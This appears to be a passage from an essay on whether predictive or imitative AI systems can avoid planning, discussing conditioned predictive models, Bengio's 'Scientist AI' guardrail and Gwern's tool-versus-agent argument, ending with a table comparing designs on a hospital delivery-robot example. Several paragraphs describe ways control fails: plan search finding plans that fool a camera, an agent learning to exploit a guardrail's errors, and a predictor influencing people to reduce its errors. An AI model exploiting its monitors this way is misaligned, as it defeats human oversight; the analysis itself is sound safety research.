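Trial and error can become planning. If an agent runs five versions of a program in a sealed-off copy of the system and installs the best one, it has compared the consequences of several candidates before acting. It has planned with an exact simulator instead of a learned predictor. Software is unusual in that the system an agent acts on is so easy to copy.

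### Can a mimic of planners avoid planning?

People plan, so a good enough imitator of people may have to plan as well. Suppose a system must predict what a mathematician will write after two weeks of work on a problem. Simulating the mathematician's brain would take far too much computation. It would take less to work out what the mathematician is trying to prove and then try to prove it. This requires deciding which ideas to pursue, and a system that does that as well as the mathematician is planning, at least about its own thinking.

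One reply is that a predictor doesn't need a faculty for everything it predicts. Weather models don't contain weather, and people predict each other's behaviour quite well from rough impressions. This is convincing for predicting a person's next minute, but much less so for predicting two weeks of original work, such as proving a theorem, because rough impressions of the person won't produce the proof.

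Another reply is that planning could emerge in the imitator through training, without designers building or understanding it. That is probably true, as the Sokoban network shows, but it means the imitator plans. It could also be unsafe, because an imitator might be very good at planning towards a goal and only fairly good at working out which goal the person has. It would predict ordinary cases correctly but occasionally produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal.

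The searchless chess transformer is the best available test of the argument. It played well without repeating Stockfish's search, but it remained clearly weaker than the engine it copied. Such gaps could be much larger on problems like the fire officer's lists.

Imitators can close some of the gap by copying the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. A language model that has learned from people's written reasoning can compare its options in writing, which is a way of planning learned by imitation. So imitation works without planning where the expert's choices follow a learnable pattern, as most movements in folding a shirt probably do. It is most likely to need planning where the expert had to think for a long time.

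### Predictors that leave the choice to others

Some designs keep the predictor but don't automate the choice. In the simplest, a person chooses. For example, the machine predicts 9 minutes for A and 6 for B, and a porter presses a button to pick one. Weather forecasts already work this way, with computers predicting the weather and people deciding whether to evacuate the coast.

A person who looks at only a few options is also much less likely to come across a plan that exploits the predictor's flaws. Suppose one plan in a million fools the SmartVault's camera. Three ordinary plans have about a three-in-a-million chance of including one, while a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand. This protection disappears if a search program chooses the few options the person sees.

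In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest a more ambitious use of a predictor. They start from the SmartVault and agree that planning directly with its predictor would be dangerous. They propose conditioning the predictor instead, which means giving it some observations and having it predict what else would be observed. For example, given the first page of a researcher's project, a good enough model could predict the report that the researcher would write a year later. People would then read the predicted report and decide what to do.

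"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that conditioning a predictive model is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. One reason is that "predict accurately" is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a system that really pursues it. The paper also assumes that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

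Conditioning can also go wrong, because the model infers whatever circumstances would best explain what it is given. If the hospital's log model has no information about whether the door is locked and somebody gives it "Medicine arrived after 4 minutes", it will infer that the door was open and write "Entered A", even if it was locked. Another problem is that people can condition only on observations, so asking for a future in which the camera shows a diamond may produce one in which somebody has tampered with the camera.

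Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will predict the output of another AI system. If the model predicts that AI will write most research reports in ten years, then asking it for a brilliant report from that year means asking it to imitate an AI, possibly a malicious one. They propose conditioning the model carefully so that it predicts people instead. Even then, a model that predicts a year of somebody's research may have to plan internally, for the reason given above.

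### The "Scientist AI"

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a predictor that has no goals. He compares it to the laws of physics, which determine what happens without preferring any outcome. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

The system takes a statement in ordinary language and some context, and outputs the probability that it is true given all the data. Much of what people write is false or self-serving, so the designers relabel the training data. A proved theorem goes in as a fact, while a tweet that says X goes in as "someone wrote X". The model can then learn to explain why people write things without adopting their aims, and users can ask about X itself instead of what a person would say about it.

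Bengio wants to use the predictor as a guardrail. Another system proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that chance is confidently below a limit. He argues that with enough data and computation, the predictor's confident answers will be right, though it may still answer "unknown" to questions it could have settled. This is tolerable in a guardrail because people can block the action when the answer is "unknown".

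Bengio also argues that training is unlikely to produce an agent by accident. In Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good, and a game needs about a hundred good moves, so a random policy wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Policies that reliably achieve difficult goals are therefore extremely rare, and he expects predictors that secretly pursue goals to be extremely rare too.

By itself this is a weak argument, since training finds winning Go policies without much trouble despite those odds, and accurate predictors are also a tiny share of all possible predictors. The case for safety depends much more on the conditions Bengio sets, which are meant to keep training from pushing the predictor towards agency, than on the odds. The predictor must not interact with the world while it learns, and its training must not reward it for reducing future errors, because it could reduce those by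 influencing people.

### Would they be good enough?

The argument for all these designs is that a system that doesn't choose actions has no plan that people could obstruct. The usual objection, which repeats the earlier premise about competition, is that such a system will lose to systems that act on their own. Gwern Branwen made this objection at length in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He added that agents can become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute and which data to gather.

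Speed is the clearest difficulty. A π0.7 robot makes up to 50 movements a second, too many for a person to approve one at a time. People can choose among outcomes only for slow, important decisions, although those may be the ones where a dangerous plan would do the most harm. Bengio's guardrail can work faster than people, but it needs an agent to propose the actions, so the whole system still includes an agent. He accepts that the agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's errors and says designers will have to prevent this.

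A more awkward problem is that a good predictor already provides most of what a planner needs. Anyone with access to it could write a short program that lists some actions, uses the predictor to estimate what each would lead to, and carries out the best one. Leaving out the automated choice is therefore a decision about how to use the system, and everyone with a copy would have to stick to it.

### The locked door again

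In the table, the lock is on and a notice says so, which makes the trip 9 minutes through A and 6 through B. The ward then asks for quiet, so minutes in B count double and A becomes the better choice.

| Way of acting | Where prediction enters | With the lock on | When the ward asks for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Only in the rate of change | Enters A and presses on the door, 9 minutes | No change |
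| Brooks's layers | Nowhere | Turns away from the door and wanders, 10 minutes at best | Needs a new layer |
| Learned policy | Perhaps in training | Takes B if it practised with notices, 6 minutes | Still takes B until retrained |
| Successor features | In stored totals for each route | Takes B, 6 minutes | Switches to A at once |
| Imitation | In the heads of the porters it copies | Takes B if the porters did, 6 minutes | Takes A only if the recordings cover such requests |
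| Asking for an outcome | In the link between actions and results | Takes B if asked for 6 minutes, may take A if asked for 4 | Needs recordings labelled for noise |
| World-action model | In a pictured success | Pictures itself in B and follows, 6 minutes | Takes A if the instruction changes the picture |
| Trial in the world | Nowhere | Tries A, turns back, takes B, 10 minutes | Finds out from complaints |
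| A person chooses | In the times shown to the person | The person picks B, 6 minutes plus the wait | The person picks A |
| Conditioned predictor | In the whole answer | Given the notice and "arrived after 6 minutes", writes "Entered B" | Takes A if the prompt describes a quiet trip |
| "Scientist AI" as guardrail | In the estimate of harm | Blocks A if the medicine would spoil, but can't suggest B | People must set a new limit |
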